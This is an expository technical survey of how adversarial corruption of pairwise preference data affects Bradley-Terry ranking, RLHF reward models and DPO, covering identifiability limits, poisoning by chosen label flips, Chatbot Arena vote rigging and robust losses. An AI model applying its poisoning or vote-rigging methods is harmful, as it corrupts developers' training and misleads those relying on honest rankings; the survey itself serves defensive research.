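Coverage can be described with a graph when people repeatedly compare some pairs from a fixed list of items. In *Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Comparisons in the Presence of Adversarial Corruptions*, Agarwal, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) work out exactly how much corruption such data can tolerate. Each item is a point in the graph, and an edge joins two items if people have compared them. Each edge is labeled with the share of L comparisons that the first item won. Item i has a positive weight wᵢ and beats item j with probability wᵢ/(wᵢ +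 wⱼ), which is the Bradley-Terry model with reward log wᵢ.

The attacker knows the honest data and the true weights, and may add edges with any labels, delete edges, or change the labels on existing ones. Corruption is therefore counted in edges, each with all of its L comparisons, rather than in individual preference labels.

Their example has five items with true weights proportional to 7, 14, 14, 14 and 21. The attacker wants to promote items 1 and 2, and changes only the edges between those two and the rest:

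| Pair | Honest share won by the first item | Share after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 and 3 | 1/3 | 7/11 |
| 1 and 4 | 1/3 | 7/11 |
| 2 and 4 | 1/2 | 7/9 |
| 3 and 4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 and 5 | 2/5 | 2/5 |
| 4 and 5 | 2/5 | 2/5 |

The last column fits weights of 14, 28, 8, 8 and 12 perfectly. Item 1 had the lowest weight before and now ranks above items 3, 4 and 5. The attacker has added log 3.5, or about 1.25, to the rewards of items 1 and 2 relative to the others. The order within each group hasn't changed, and nothing in the data shows that anyone interfered.

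A cut divides the items into two groups, and an edge crosses the cut if it joins items in different groups. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, as L goes to infinity, the data determine the true weights if and only if honest edges strictly outnumber corrupted ones across every cut.

The condition is necessary because violating it creates another pair of indistinguishable worlds. Raising the rewards of everything on one side of any cut by a constant gives a false set of weights. If at least half of the edges crossing the cut are corrupted, the attacker can make them fit the false weights while the honest ones fit the true weights. The false weights then fit the crossing edges at least as well as the true ones, and edges within each side fit both, so an observer can't tell which crossing edges are honest.

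To see that the condition is sufficient, suppose that two different sets of weights each fit a strict majority of the edges across every cut. We place two items in the same group if the ratio of their weights is the same in both sets. Because the sets differ, there are at least two groups. No edge between one group and the remaining items can fit both sets, because the items it joins would then be in the same group. But two strict majorities of the edges across that cut must share at least one edge, which is a contradiction.

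In the five-item example, the attacker could have done damage by corrupting one of the seven edges rather than three. Item 5 has only two edges, so corrupting one of them leaves the item's weight undetermined.

Larger graphs can be just as fragile. Suppose there are two groups of 100 items, and people compare each item with all 99 others in its own group and with one item in the other group. Only 100 of the 10,000 edges connect the groups. Corrupting 50 of these, which is 0.5% of all edges and at most 1% of any item's edges, makes it impossible to tell how the groups compare. This is the rare-feature problem again, with group membership as the feature.

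When few comparisons connect two groups of items, estimates across the groups are less accurate even if all the data is honest. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) bounds the maximum likelihood estimate's error for a pair of items partly by their effective resistance, which is the electrical resistance between the two items if every comparison were an identical resistor. Repeating the honest comparisons between the two groups lowers both the resistance and the error. But when half of the connecting edges are corrupt, the two halves support incompatible answers, and repeating comparisons on the honest half only makes one of those answers more precise.

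### Why a quarter is the limit on random graphs

An Erdős–Rényi graph joins each pair of items independently with the same probability p. If p is large enough, the graph has no thin cuts, because the number of edges across every cut is close to its average. Agarwal and colleagues let the attacker corrupt at most a fraction γ of each item's edges in such a graph. They find that, with high probability, the true weights are identifiable under every attack if γ is below 1/4, and some attack makes them unidentifiable if γ is above 1/4.

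The figure comes from dividing the items into two equal groups. Suppose there are 1,000 items with about 100 edges each. About 50 of each item's edges lead to the other group. To remove the honest majority among those 50, the attacker has to corrupt about 25, which is a quarter of the item's edges. In any smaller group, a larger share of the edges lead outside, so the attacker has to corrupt more edges per item.

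This result requires the limit on how many of each item's edges an attacker can corrupt. Without that limit, an attacker could leave one item's score undetermined by corrupting 50 of its 100 edges, which is only 0.1% of the graph's total of about 50,000.

A quarter is enough to defeat every method because the adversary can coordinate the corruption. Random outliers rarely agree on the same false answer, and Chen (2014) shows in *Information Recovery from Pairwise Measurements* that exact recovery is possible even when most measurements are corrupted in this random way.

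The cut theorem and the 5ε bound are compatible because they allow the attacker to do different things. The cut theorem guarantees exact recovery despite corruption, while the 5ε bound describes an error that never goes away. In the graph model, an uncorrupted edge has exactly the right label once L is large, so finding the corrupt edges is enough for exact recovery. An attacker who flips 5% of the labels on every edge corrupts all of the edges, so the theorem offers no protection. In the running example, this attack lowers the gap by 0.24 and cannot be detected.

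Preference data for language models are also much sparser than these graphs. Annotators compare responses to the same prompt, often only once, so the graph of responses splits into one small piece per prompt. Only features shared by responses to different prompts connect the pieces. The cut theorem's proof extends to linear rewards if one counts, for each pair of candidate rewards, the kinds of comparison to which they assign different gaps. But each kind still needs many labels for its share of wins to be accurate.

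### Finding the corrupt edges

The theorem doesn't supply a practical method. Checking every cut is infeasible for more than a few dozen items, because n items have 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 cuts. On a random graph with γ below 1/4, only the true weights fit more than three quarters of every item's edges. This makes a proposed answer easy to check, but it doesn't provide a way to find the true weights.

Agarwal and colleagues' algorithm checks for contradictions around cycles. With uncorrupted labels, the odds p/(1 − p) multiply to 1 around any cycle. In the five-item example, going from item 3 to 4 to 5 and back to 3 gives 1 × 2/3 × 3/2 = 1. If the attacker changes the label between items 4 and 5 to 1/2, its odds become 1 and the product becomes 3/2. At least one of the three edges must be corrupt, but this cycle alone isn't enough to tell which.

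The algorithm gives each edge a suspicion score between 0 and 1. The scores on every short inconsistent cycle must add up to at least 1, while the scores on any one item's edges may add up to no more than a small fraction of the number of those edges. Finding such scores is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. The algorithm then deletes the edges with high scores and applies an ordinary ranking method to the rest.

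It works because random graphs have short paths. Suppose a badly corrupted edge survives the deletion. Agarwal and colleagues prove that a short path of surviving honest edges joins its two ends. The edge and this path form an inconsistent cycle, whose scores should add up to at least 1. But every surviving edge has a low score, and the cycle is too short for low scores to add up to 1, so no badly corrupted edge can survive.

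This proof covers a corruption rate per item of at most

log(d) / (125 log n),

where n is the number of items and d = np the average number of edges per item. With 10,000 items and 100 edges each, the formula gives 0.4%, compared with an identifiability threshold of 25%. As 0.4% of 100 edges is less than one edge, the guarantee doesn't yet cover any corruption at all. It starts to cover a single bad edge per item at about 215 edges each. Sparse graphs do worse because their cycles are longer, which spreads the suspicion over more edges.

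In experiments the method tolerated far more corruption than the proof guarantees. The simulated graphs had 50 items with about eight edges each, and the attacker corrupted edges across a cut, as in the five-item example. Corruption rates ranged from 5% to 25% per item, while the proof covers about 0.4% for graphs of this kind. The method's error stayed flat until the rate became too high and some corrupted edges went undetected, whereas the error of maximum likelihood rose steadily. Results were similar on two real datasets, of 12 and 16 items. Agarwal and colleagues chose these because they contain complete rankings, from which a well-connected graph can be built. Two other datasets common in this field, GIF and YouTube, have cuts where corrupting a single edge is enough to defeat every method.

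They left open whether any efficient algorithm could recover the weights on every graph that satisfies the cut condition. For exact honest labels the answer is yes, and the method is an old one. Let ℓᵤᵥ be the log-odds on the edge between u and v, and choose the rewards that minimise the sum of absolute errors,

Σ |ℓᵤᵥ − (rᵤ − rᵥ)|.

If only one item's reward is unknown, the least-absolute-error fit is the median of the values that its edges imply, which is right whenever most of those edges are honest. In general, suppose a candidate fit differs from the true rewards by dᵤ at each item u. Compared with the true rewards, each honest edge adds |dᵤ − dᵥ| to the sum of absolute errors, and each corrupt edge reduces it by at most |dᵤ − dᵥ|. Each level t between the smallest and largest d splits the items into those with d above t and the rest, and the edge between u and v crosses this cut over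 a range of t of length |dᵤ − dᵥ|. Since honest edges outnumber corrupt ones across every cut, they add more to the sum than the corrupt edges can subtract, so the true rewards have the smallest sum. Finding them is again a linear program, and it works up to the 1/4 threshold on random graphs.

A gap remains for finite samples. If honest log-odds are off by up to η, the same argument bounds the error in any reward gap by 2Hη/m, where H is the number of honest edges and m is the smallest majority across any cut. For 1,000 items with 100 edges each, this bound is about 1,000η, which is too weak to be useful. The cycle-based algorithm has a much better guarantee for finite L, matching the best known rate for honest data up to constants, but only at the low corruption rates it tolerates.

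Other work hasn't closed this gap. Lerman and Shi (2019), in *Robust Group Synchronization via Cycle-Edge Message Passing*, also use cycles, for a wider class of problems that includes recovering unknown rotations. In one simulation that concentrated the corruption around chosen items, recovery stayed nearly exact until the attacker had chosen 40% of the items. According to Agarwal and colleagues, the paper's guarantee requires at least three quarters of the short cycles through every edge to be free of other corrupt edges, which rules out sparse graphs. *Byzantine Spectral Ranking* (2022) reaches a limit of one half, but for malicious annotators rather than corrupted pairs.

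Nguyen, Naresh and Tulabandhula (2024), in *CURATRON*, study the problem for language models. They arrange the log-odds for all pairs of responses in a table. Under the Bradley-Terry model this table is a matrix of rank 2, so they use robust principal component analysis to split the observed table into a low-rank part and a sparse part that contains the corruption. They say the method tolerates a number of corrupted comparisons per response proportional to n, the number of responses.

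The guarantee behind that claim allows only n/(1024μ²) corrupted pairs per response, where μ measures how unevenly the structure is spread over the table. By the paper's formula, μ² is at least n/2, so the guarantee allows less than one corrupted pair. If μ is computed from its definition instead, μ² is about 2 for evenly spaced rewards, and the guarantee covers 0.05% of each response's pairs. The cycle-based formula gives 0.8% when people have compared every pair. In simulations with 500 items, the *CURATRON* method kept its error low with about 20% of pairs corrupted, but the corruptions had random positions and signs. An attack like the one on the five items would be a harder test, because the whole table still has rank 2 after it, which leaves no sparse part to remove.

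## How does ordinary maximum likelihood fail?

Maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit a reward model, has no protection against malicious comparisons. An attacker who can give a comparison any features needs only one to reverse a learned preference, however many honest comparisons there are. Attackers who can only change labels are much weaker, and if the comparisons cover every feature well, no other method can limit the damage from flipped labels much better than maximum likelihood does.

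### Comparisons with features of the attacker's choice

Croux and colleagues proved two theorems about logistic regression when an attacker adds m points with arbitrary features to a clean sample. The first is that the length of the estimated weight vector stays below a bound that depends only on m and the clean sample, however extreme the added points are.

The proof bounds the estimate by comparing its loss with the loss at zero weights. With zero weights, the model gives every label a probability of one half, so the total loss is (n + m) log 2 whatever the attacker added. The theorem assumes that the honest labels overlap, meaning that no choice of weights puts all of them on the correct side. Whichever direction the weights point in, at least one honest point is therefore on the wrong side by at least some fixed distance δ > 0. With weights of length R, that point alone adds at least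 log(1 + e^(Rδ)) to the loss, which is more than Rδ. Once R exceeds (n + m) log 2 / δ, the weights fit worse than zero weights, so they can't be the estimate. The theorem corrected a claim in a 1989 paper by Künsch, Stefanski and Carroll that extreme added points could send the estimate to infinity.

Adding points leaves the overlap in place, but replacing points can remove it. The number of replacements that Christmann found necessary for an infinite estimate is the number of observations in the overlap, such as the 269 honest labels for the worse response in the running example. A small honest sample may have no overlap to begin with. Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada (2026), in *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression*, study Gaussian features with d weights and a true weight vector of length B. They prove that a finite estimate exists with high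 probability once the number of comparisons exceeds a constant times B·d, and that a sample much smaller than this is not enough. (For B below e, the formula uses e.)

Croux and colleagues' second theorem is that, in a model with p − 1 slopes and an intercept, an attacker can make the estimate implode by adding 2(p − 1) points, which bring all the slopes as close to zero as the attacker likes. The attacker places two points far out along each feature's axis and gives them opposite labels. If a slope is large enough to matter at that distance, one of the two labels gets a tiny probability, and its loss alone exceeds (n + m) log 2. The model could avoid this only if the boundary between the two predicted labels passed close to all the distant points. The boundary would then be so far from the honest data that the model would confidently predict the same label for every honest point, which would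 raise the loss just as much. The number of added points needed doesn't grow with the honest sample, so the breakdown point tends to zero.

A preference model has no intercept, and a single malicious comparison can make the fitted gap negative. Suppose an attacker adds one comparison to the 1,000 honest ones in the running example, with a difference feature A times as long and a label that favours the worse response. At a fitted gap of zero, the honest labels pull the estimate up with strength 731 − 500 = 231, and the malicious label pulls it down with strength A/2. Because the loss is convex, the fitted gap is negative exactly when the downward pull at zero is stronger, which happens when A exceeds 462. However, no value of A takes the fitted gap below about −0.0012, because the model already fits the malicious label well by then.

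With more than one feature, an attack can push a positive weight well below zero. A malicious comparison with a very large feature difference v forces θ̂·v to be roughly zero or less, and the fitted weights are roughly those that minimise the honest loss under this constraint. Suppose the true weights are (1, 1), v points along (1, 0.5), and the honest loss has the same curvature in every direction. The fitted weights are then (−0.2, 0.4), so the model penalises the first feature even though people like it.

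Mislabelled points can also do damage without being extremely far from the rest. Croux and colleagues simulated samples of 100 points with two features, both with a true slope of 0.141, and added 11 mislabelled points whose features were about three times as spread out as those of the clean points. The average fitted slopes fell to about 0.02, and the share of clean points that the model classified correctly fell from 63.8% to 59.4%. Discarding points with unusual features before fitting kept this share at 63.5%. Such screening doesn't help when the features are ordinary and only the labels are false.

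Implosion is also harder to notice than explosion, because standard errors explode along with an exploding estimate but don't reveal an imploding one. Implosion can also cause methods that set small weights to exactly zero to drop a relevant feature. In *Robust Parametric Classification and Variable Selection by a Minimum Distance Criterion*, Chi and Scott (2018) combined one relevant feature with 999 irrelevant ones. After they added five or ten outliers, the relevant feature's weight was indistinguishable from the noise.

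### Every flip shifts the gradient by a fixed vector

An attacker who can change only labels cannot add long difference features, but can easily calculate the effect of each flip. A flip either adds θ·x to the total loss or subtracts it, so the gradient shifts by x or −x, whatever θ is. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* proves this for linear reward models and for a simple class of DPO policies. In a neural reward model, the shift is the difference between the gradients of the two responses' rewards. This difference changes during training, so an attacker can calculate it only for particular values of the network's parameters.

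The paper uses this identity to build an attack. The attacker picks the weights θ† that the developer should end up with and computes g†, the gradient of the honest loss at θ†. The attacker then looks for label flips that shift the gradient by a total of −g†. With those labels flipped, the gradient at θ† is zero, and because the loss is convex, θ† is the new estimate. In the running example, a tie corresponds to a gap of zero, where the gradient is −231. Each flip adds 1, so the attacker needs 231 flips to force a tie.

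With many features, finding the smallest set of flips is NP-hard in general, but the number of flips needed is at least the length of g† divided by the length of the longest difference feature. The paper offers two approximate methods. The greedy one repeatedly picks the comparison whose shift best aligns with what remains to be cancelled. The other uses lattice reduction, which finds short integer combinations of vectors, and is practical only for small sets.

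In a test on 50 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, both methods received only the target that flipping seven particular labels would produce, and both found exactly those seven. The greedy method took 0.14 milliseconds and the other took 0.69 seconds. The resulting policy was 0.224 away from the policy trained on honest labels, about 19 times its distance from the target. On synthetic data with 200 comparisons, the greedy method was guaranteed in theory to succeed for up to three flips, but it still found most of the flips when there were well over three.

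These experiments show that an attacker can quickly find a suitable set of label flips when one exists. But every target came from a known set of flips, so the experiments don't measure how many labels an attacker would need to flip to reach a target of their own choosing.

### How far flipped labels can move the estimate

For maximum likelihood, the identity leads to a bound on the damage from any set of flips. The bound needs several assumptions:

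- The reward is linear in fixed features, honest labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the true weight vector θ* has length at most B.
- The difference features are isotropic, which means that they vary equally in all directions and are uncorrelated. They are also sub-Gaussian, so extreme values are about as rare as under a normal distribution.
- The attacker may see all the data, but changes only labels, and at most a fraction ε of them.
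- There are many more comparisons than features, and ε is small enough for the estimate to stay near θ*.

We first bound the gradient of the average loss at θ*. Sampling noise in the honest labels contributes about √(d/n), where d is the number of features. The flips add (1/n) times a sum of εn vectors, each of length about √d. In well-spread data these vectors can't all point the same way, so the flips add less than ε√d. In any direction u, they contribute at most the sum of the εn largest values of |u·x|, divided by n. For sub-Gaussian features, those values are typically of size √log(1/ε), so their contribution is at most a constant times ε√log(1/ε). An attacker who picks u after seeing the data can add a term of order √(εd/n), which is smaller than the sampling noise.

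The next step uses the curvature of the loss, which flips leave unchanged. Near θ*, the curvature in every direction is at least some κ > 0 that depends on B and on the features' tails. A gradient of length g at θ* can therefore move the minimum by at most g/κ. Chardon and colleagues combine a gradient bound and a curvature bound in the same way for honest data. The result here is

‖θ̂ − θ*‖ ≤ (C/κ) · [√(d/n) + ε√log(1/ε)],

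where C is a constant. The number of features appears only in the first term, which vanishes as data accumulate. The second term is the attacker's lasting effect. Since every method has an unavoidable error of order ε, a better estimator, including one that trims suspicious comparisons, can improve on maximum likelihood's rate by at most a factor of √log(1/ε).

The size of the shift depends on the assumption that the features have sub-Gaussian tails. If we assume only that they have bounded variance, the same argument gives a shift of order √ε, which at ε = 1% is 10% before constants, instead of about 2%.

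Suppose the features are standard Gaussian, the true weights are near zero, and an attacker flips 5% of the labels to push the weights as far as possible in direction u. Only about half of the labels are worth flipping, because the others already favor u. Of that half, the attacker flips those with the largest |u·x|. The cutoff is 1.645, which |u·x| exceeds in 10% of all comparisons. These flips shift the average gradient along u by the standard normal density at 1.645, which is 0.103. The curvature at zero is 1/4, so the estimate moves by 4 × 0.103 = 0.41, or about 0.43 after allowing for the decline in curvature away from zero. With 4,096 features, a bound that adds up the lengths of the flipped vectors would allow a shift of 12.8.

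No method can guarantee an error below 0.25 in this example, and maximum likelihood's error of 0.41 is about 1.6 times that limit. At ε = 0.1%, its error is 0.013 and the limit is 0.005, a ratio of 2.7. This logarithmic factor grows very slowly as ε shrinks.

In the running example, all comparisons have the same difference feature, so the attacker cannot pick comparisons with longer ones, and the logarithm disappears. For small ε the shift is about 5.1ε, where 5.1 is the initial slope of the bias curve. Flipping 10% of the labels cuts the fitted gap from 1 to 0.54.

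### Where the bound fails

The result fails under poor coverage, and rescaling the features doesn't restore it. For example, suppose a feature differs by one unit in 2% of comparisons and is equal in the rest. Dividing it by its standard deviation makes the data formally isotropic, but the rescaled feature is still 0 in 98% of comparisons and about 7 or −7 in the other 2%. Its tails are therefore much heavier than those of a normal distribution, and the attacker can target exactly the comparisons where the feature is nonzero.

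Very large true gaps also make the estimate fragile, because σ is almost flat there. If every comparison has a gap of 8, only 0.034% of honest labels favour the worse response. An attacker who flips those labels makes the estimate infinite. Flipping 1% of labels to favour the worse response instead cuts the fitted gap from 8 to 4.6. Both estimates still rank the responses correctly, but the size of the gap is badly wrong. According to Chardon and colleagues, error bounds that assume only sub-Gaussian features must get exponentially worse as B grows, even for honest data. Gaussian features avoid this because some comparisons always have small gaps, where labels are informative.

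If the attacker also writes the responses, the number of features matters again. Suppose there are 4,096 standard Gaussian features, and only one has a non-zero true weight, equal to 1. The honest feature-difference vectors have a length of about 64, spread over all the coordinates. An attacker who can only flip labels must flip about 10% of them to reverse that weight, but one who can add comparisons with the same length concentrated in that feature needs them to make up only 0.65% of the data. Capping the length of feature vectors wouldn't stop this, because the malicious vectors are no longer than the honest ones.

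### Leaderboards that depend on a few votes

Public leaderboards show how maximum likelihood behaves on real preference data. On Chatbot Arena, users send a prompt to two anonymous language models and vote for the better answer. The site fits a Bradley-Terry score for each model. This fit uses the same linear reward model as before, with a feature-difference vector that has 1 for one language model, −1 for the other and 0 elsewhere.

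*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose deletion would change the top model. In a dataset of 57,477 votes, deleting two was enough. Both were losses by GPT-4-1106-preview, to the models ranked 43rd and 45th, and deleting them moved it from second place to first.

To find such votes, they estimated how much each one contributes to the gap between two models' scores. This is roughly the vote's gradient, (y − σ(θ·x))x, divided by the curvature of the log-likelihood. The gradient is larger for surprising results. If a model had a 95% chance of winning, y − σ(θ·x) has size 0.95 for a loss and 0.05 for a win, so deleting a loss changes the scores more. They then refitted the scores without the chosen votes to confirm that the ranking changed.

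Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) ran a similar search in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* and also considered flipped votes. The table gives the number of votes each search needed to change the top model.

| Dataset | Votes | Deletions, 2025 search | Deletions, 2026 search | Flips, 2026 search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
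| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 49,938 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Vision Arena | about 29,850 | 28 | 50 | 25 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 179 | 12 |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 | 92 | 46 |

All these counts are upper limits because both searches use approximations. On WebDev Arena, the later search needed 179 deletions, while the earlier one needed 18. On MT-Bench, the number of flips needed was exactly half the number of deletions. We would expect this ratio when the models are evenly matched, because deleting a vote then removes a pull of one half on the fitted scores, while flipping it changes that pull by one.

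A small number of votes can change the winner because the leading models are nearly tied. If two models meet n times and the true gap g is small, reversing their order takes about ng/4 flipped votes. The standard error of the estimated gap is about 2/√n, so a lead of z standard errors disappears after about z√n/2 flips. For a lead of two standard errors, this is 100 flips out of 10,000 votes, or 1,000 out of a million. A lead can therefore be statistically significant and depend on only 0.1% of the votes. Confidence intervals don't account for an attack because they measure how much the scores would vary across random samples of voters, and an attacker's votes are not random.

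The top two models on Chatbot Arena were much closer than that. When Huang and colleagues deleted 1% of the votes at random, the top model changed in 23 of 100 trials, but it never changed in the other datasets. Requiring a lead to be clear of the confidence intervals makes rankings harder to change. Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that changing a ranking by this stricter standard took 13 times as many votes on average, but rankings in several datasets could still be changed with at most 5% of the votes.

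MT-Bench was the most robust of the language-model datasets. Huang and colleagues suggest that this may be because of its expert annotators and carefully designed questions. It also has only six models, which leaves more room for gaps between adjacent models in the ranking. It has fewer votes too, so a lead of a given number of standard errors depends on a larger share of the votes.

Anyone can cast new votes on Chatbot Arena, but changing old ones would require access to the site's records. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) simulated adding votes to about 1.7 million past ones. Any particular model appears in only about 1% of new battles, so an attacker who waits for it may need more than 10,000 votes to gain one place. They showed that voting strategically in every battle can raise a model's rank with hundreds of votes, because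 the Bradley-Terry model fits all the scores together. A vote against the model one place ahead lowers that model's score even if the attacker's favourite isn't in the battle. A vote for a third model raises that model's score, which makes the favourite's past wins against it count for more. The attacker has to identify which models wrote the anonymous answers, and Min and colleagues trained a classifier to do this.

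Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) report similar results in *Leaderboard Hacking* for a dataset of about 100,000 votes on 55 models. Moving a model up two or three places often took fewer than 2,000 added votes, and with 10,000 some models rose by up to 20 places. They also found an attack that needs no false votes. When they added ten copies of an existing model, each with the same results as the original, the model that benefited most rose from 19th to 4th. Extra copies would leave the ranking unchanged if the votes fitted the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, but these don't, so the ranking also depends on which models people compare.

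## Do loss functions built for noisy labels stop chosen ones?

In the running example, changing the loss function can't raise the limit of 23.1% flipped labels. With several kinds of comparison, a different loss can give some kinds more weight than others, which can help only if the attacker corrupts the kinds that get less weight.

### How a loss weighs a surprising label

Let m be the fitted gap in the direction of the label, which is θ·x if the annotator preferred the first response and −θ·x otherwise. A negative m means that the label contradicts the model. The label's weight is −ℓ′(m), the negative slope of the loss ℓ, which determines how strongly the label pulls on the estimate. For log-loss, ℓ(m) = log(1 + e^(−m)) and the weight is σ(−m), which equals |y − σ(θ·x)|.

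The influence of a label is how far the estimate shifts per unit of malicious fraction, when that fraction is tiny. It equals the label's weight times its difference feature, divided by the curvature of the average loss. In the running example, an added label for the worse response has a weight of 0.731 and the curvature is 0.197, so the influence is −3.7. Adding 1% of such labels lowers the gap by about 0.037. A loss is redescending if the influence of a label returns to zero as the label becomes more surprising. Log-loss is not redescending, because its weight rises towards 1.

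Now suppose that all comparisons are of one kind and a share p of the labels favours the better response. At a fitted gap g, the average loss is pℓ(g) + (1 − p)ℓ(−g). Subtracting the average loss at the opposite gap, −g, leaves

(2p − 1) · [ℓ(g) − ℓ(−g)].

Any reasonable loss is lower for labels that agree with the model, so the bracket is negative when g is positive. The sign of the fitted gap therefore never matches the minority of labels, even under a non-convex loss. At most, a loss can make the gap exactly zero when the labels are almost evenly split.

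### Bounded losses from robust statistics

Bianco and Yohai proposed a robust form of logistic regression in 1996, which Bianco, Boente and Chebi (2019), in *Penalized robust estimators in logistic regression with applications to sparse models*, extend to models with many irrelevant features. It applies a bounded function b to the log-loss, so that no label can cost more than a fixed amount. Bounding alone would bias the estimate even with honest labels, so the method adds a correction:

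φ = b(ℓ(m)) + G(σ(m)) + G(1 − σ(m)), where G(t) = ∫₀ᵗ b′(−log u) du.

With this correction, the true weights minimise the expected loss on honest labels. Setting the gradient to zero gives

Σ ν(θ·x) (y − σ(θ·x)) x = 0,

where ν(t) = b′(−log σ(t))(1 − σ(t)) + b′(−log(1 − σ(t)))σ(t). Maximum likelihood has ν = 1 throughout.

The multiplier ν depends on the fitted gap but is the same for both labels. The method therefore reduces the weight of whole kinds of comparison, usually those with large fitted gaps, and doesn't single out the surprising labels within a kind. If there is only one kind, ν cancels and the estimate equals the maximum likelihood estimate, which is 0.54 after 10% of the labels are flipped.

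Choosing b(t) = 1 − e^(−t) gives the squared error (y − σ(θ·x))², which Chi and Scott also use. A flip then shifts the gradient by 2σ(1 − σ)x. The factor 2σ(1 − σ) is largest at a fitted gap of 0 and falls to 79% of that value at a gap of 1, 18% at 3 and 3% at 5.

This can help when different kinds of comparison share a weight. Suppose a reward has one feature with a true weight of 1. In half of the comparisons the responses differ by one unit, and in the other half by five. An attacker may flip 5% of all labels, always against the better response:

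| Where the attacker flips labels | Fitted weight, log-loss | Fitted weight, squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs five units apart | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Pairs one unit apart | 0.80 | 0.65 |

Squared error nearly cancels the attack on the clear pairs, but does worse than log-loss when the attacker targets the close ones instead. An attacker who knows the loss will pick the more damaging attack, which leaves a weight of 0.48 under log-loss and 0.65 under squared error. So the robust loss is better here, though by much less than in the first row.

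A bounded loss doesn't bound the influence of a comparison whose difference feature x is very long. If x is at right angles to θ, the fitted gap is zero and the comparison keeps its full weight, however long x is. According to Bianco and colleagues, Croux and Haesbroeck dealt with this in 2003 by also multiplying each term by a weight that shrinks for unusual features. This weighting, like discarding unusual points, helps against planted responses but not against flipped labels.

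Similar losses exist for DPO, which defines a response's reward as β times the log of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to that under a frozen reference model. DPO minimises log-loss on the gaps between these rewards, so weight and influence mean the same as before.

*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* introduces Hölder-DPO, which multiplies each label's weight by σ(m)^γ for some γ > 0. The paper proves that this loss is redescending and that ordinary DPO is not. To handle more than a tiny fraction of flips, it assumes that flipped labels have almost no probability under the true reward. That is false for close pairs, since a flipped label has a probability of 26.9% in the running example and 47.5% at a true gap of 0.1. With γ = 1, labels on the closest pairs get the most weight, because σ(m)σ(−m) is largest at m = 0.

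### Correcting for a known rate of random flips

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that each label flips with the same known probability ρ below one half, whatever the responses say. Their corrected loss is

[(1 − ρ)ℓ(m) − ρℓ(−m)] / (1 − 2ρ).

This equals the log-loss on the original labels when averaged over the random flips. If ℓ₊ is the loss on the original label and ℓ₋ is the loss on its opposite, the ℓ₋ terms cancel in the average and ℓ₊ is multiplied by [(1 − ρ)² − ρ²]/(1 − 2ρ), which is 1.

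Since ℓ(−m) = ℓ(m) + m, the corrected loss is ℓ(m) − ρm/(1 − 2ρ). The correction raises every label's weight by ρ/(1 − 2ρ), or 0.125 at a flip rate of 10%, including labels that contradict the model's prediction. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that this makes each update on a flipped label larger in the wrong direction. The correction works because correct labels gain the same extra weight and outnumber the flipped ones.

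For policies that are linear in fixed features, with good coverage, they prove an error of order √(d/n)/(1 − 2ρ), where d is the number of parameters, n the number of comparisons and ρ the flip rate. The error goes to zero as n grows, but reaching the same accuracy takes 1/(1 − 2ρ)² times as many comparisons as with clean labels, or 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10% and 25 times as many at 40%.

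Their experiments also use random flips. They flipped 40% of the labels and trained GPT-2 Large to write positive continuations of film reviews. The average reward after 1,000 steps was 0.99 with the correction and 0.88 with ordinary DPO. When they trained a separate reward model and then used reinforcement learning, the correction raised the final reward from 0.78 to 0.94.

Chosen flips violate the correction's assumption that labels flip at random. In the running example, the corrected estimate satisfies σ(fitted gap) = (p − ρ)/(1 − 2ρ). If 10% of labels flip at random, p falls from 0.731 to 0.685, and correcting for a 10% rate restores the gap of 1. If an attacker flips 10% of the labels against the better response, p falls to 0.631, and the corrected gap is 0.68, compared with 0.54 uncorrected. If no labels were flipped, the same correction inflates the gap to 1.32.

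To restore the gap of 1 after the chosen flips, the developer would have to assume a random flip rate of 21.6%. With honest labels, the same assumption would produce a gap of 2.28. Correction also magnifies the error once the attacker has reversed the sign of the gap. After the attacker flips a chosen 25% of labels, correcting for a 25% rate changes the gap from −0.08 to −0.15.

An older method, conservative DPO (also called label smoothing), averages the two losses as (1 − ρ)ℓ(m) + ρℓ(−m). This subtracts ρ from every weight and keeps the fitted gap from growing without limit. But it also pulls the gap towards zero, from 0.54 to 0.43 after the 10% attack. In the film-review experiment it scored 0.83, below ordinary DPO.

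### An outlier term for each comparison

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, don't assume that flips are random. Their method, R3M, adds an adjustable outlier term δ to each comparison, so that its loss is

ℓ(m + δ) + λ|δ|.

The first part lets the model explain away a surprising label by raising δ, and the second, an ℓ1 penalty, keeps most of the δs at exactly zero. For a given m, the best choice is δ = max(T − m, 0), where T = log(1/λ − 1). Substituting it back eliminates δ:

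- If m is at least T, then δ = 0 and the loss is the ordinary log-loss.
- If m is below T, then m + δ = T, and the loss is a straight line in m with slope −λ.

R3M is log-loss with the gradient capped, so a label's weight is the smaller of σ(−m) and λ. The loss remains convex, but it isn't redescending, because even an extremely surprising label keeps a weight of λ.

With λ = 0.5, the fitted gap in the running example is 1.49 with honest labels and 0.88 after the 10% attack. Smaller values of λ make the estimate behave more like a median. With λ = 0.3, the fitted gap jumps from about 0.85 to −0.85 when the majority label flips.

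Bukharin and colleagues prove that the squared error is at most a constant times (s + k)/n, where s is the number of corrupted labels and k is the number of prompt–response combinations whose rewards the model must learn. If s grows more slowly than n, the error goes to zero. For a fixed fraction ε of malicious labels, the bound on the squared error stays at order ε, so the error could be of order √ε. Maximum likelihood already has a better guarantee when coverage is good.

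The theorem also gives little information about the cap, because its penalty is equivalent to λ = 1 in the formula above. Log-loss weights never reach 1, so every δ is zero and the estimator is ordinary maximum likelihood with a limit on the size of the rewards.

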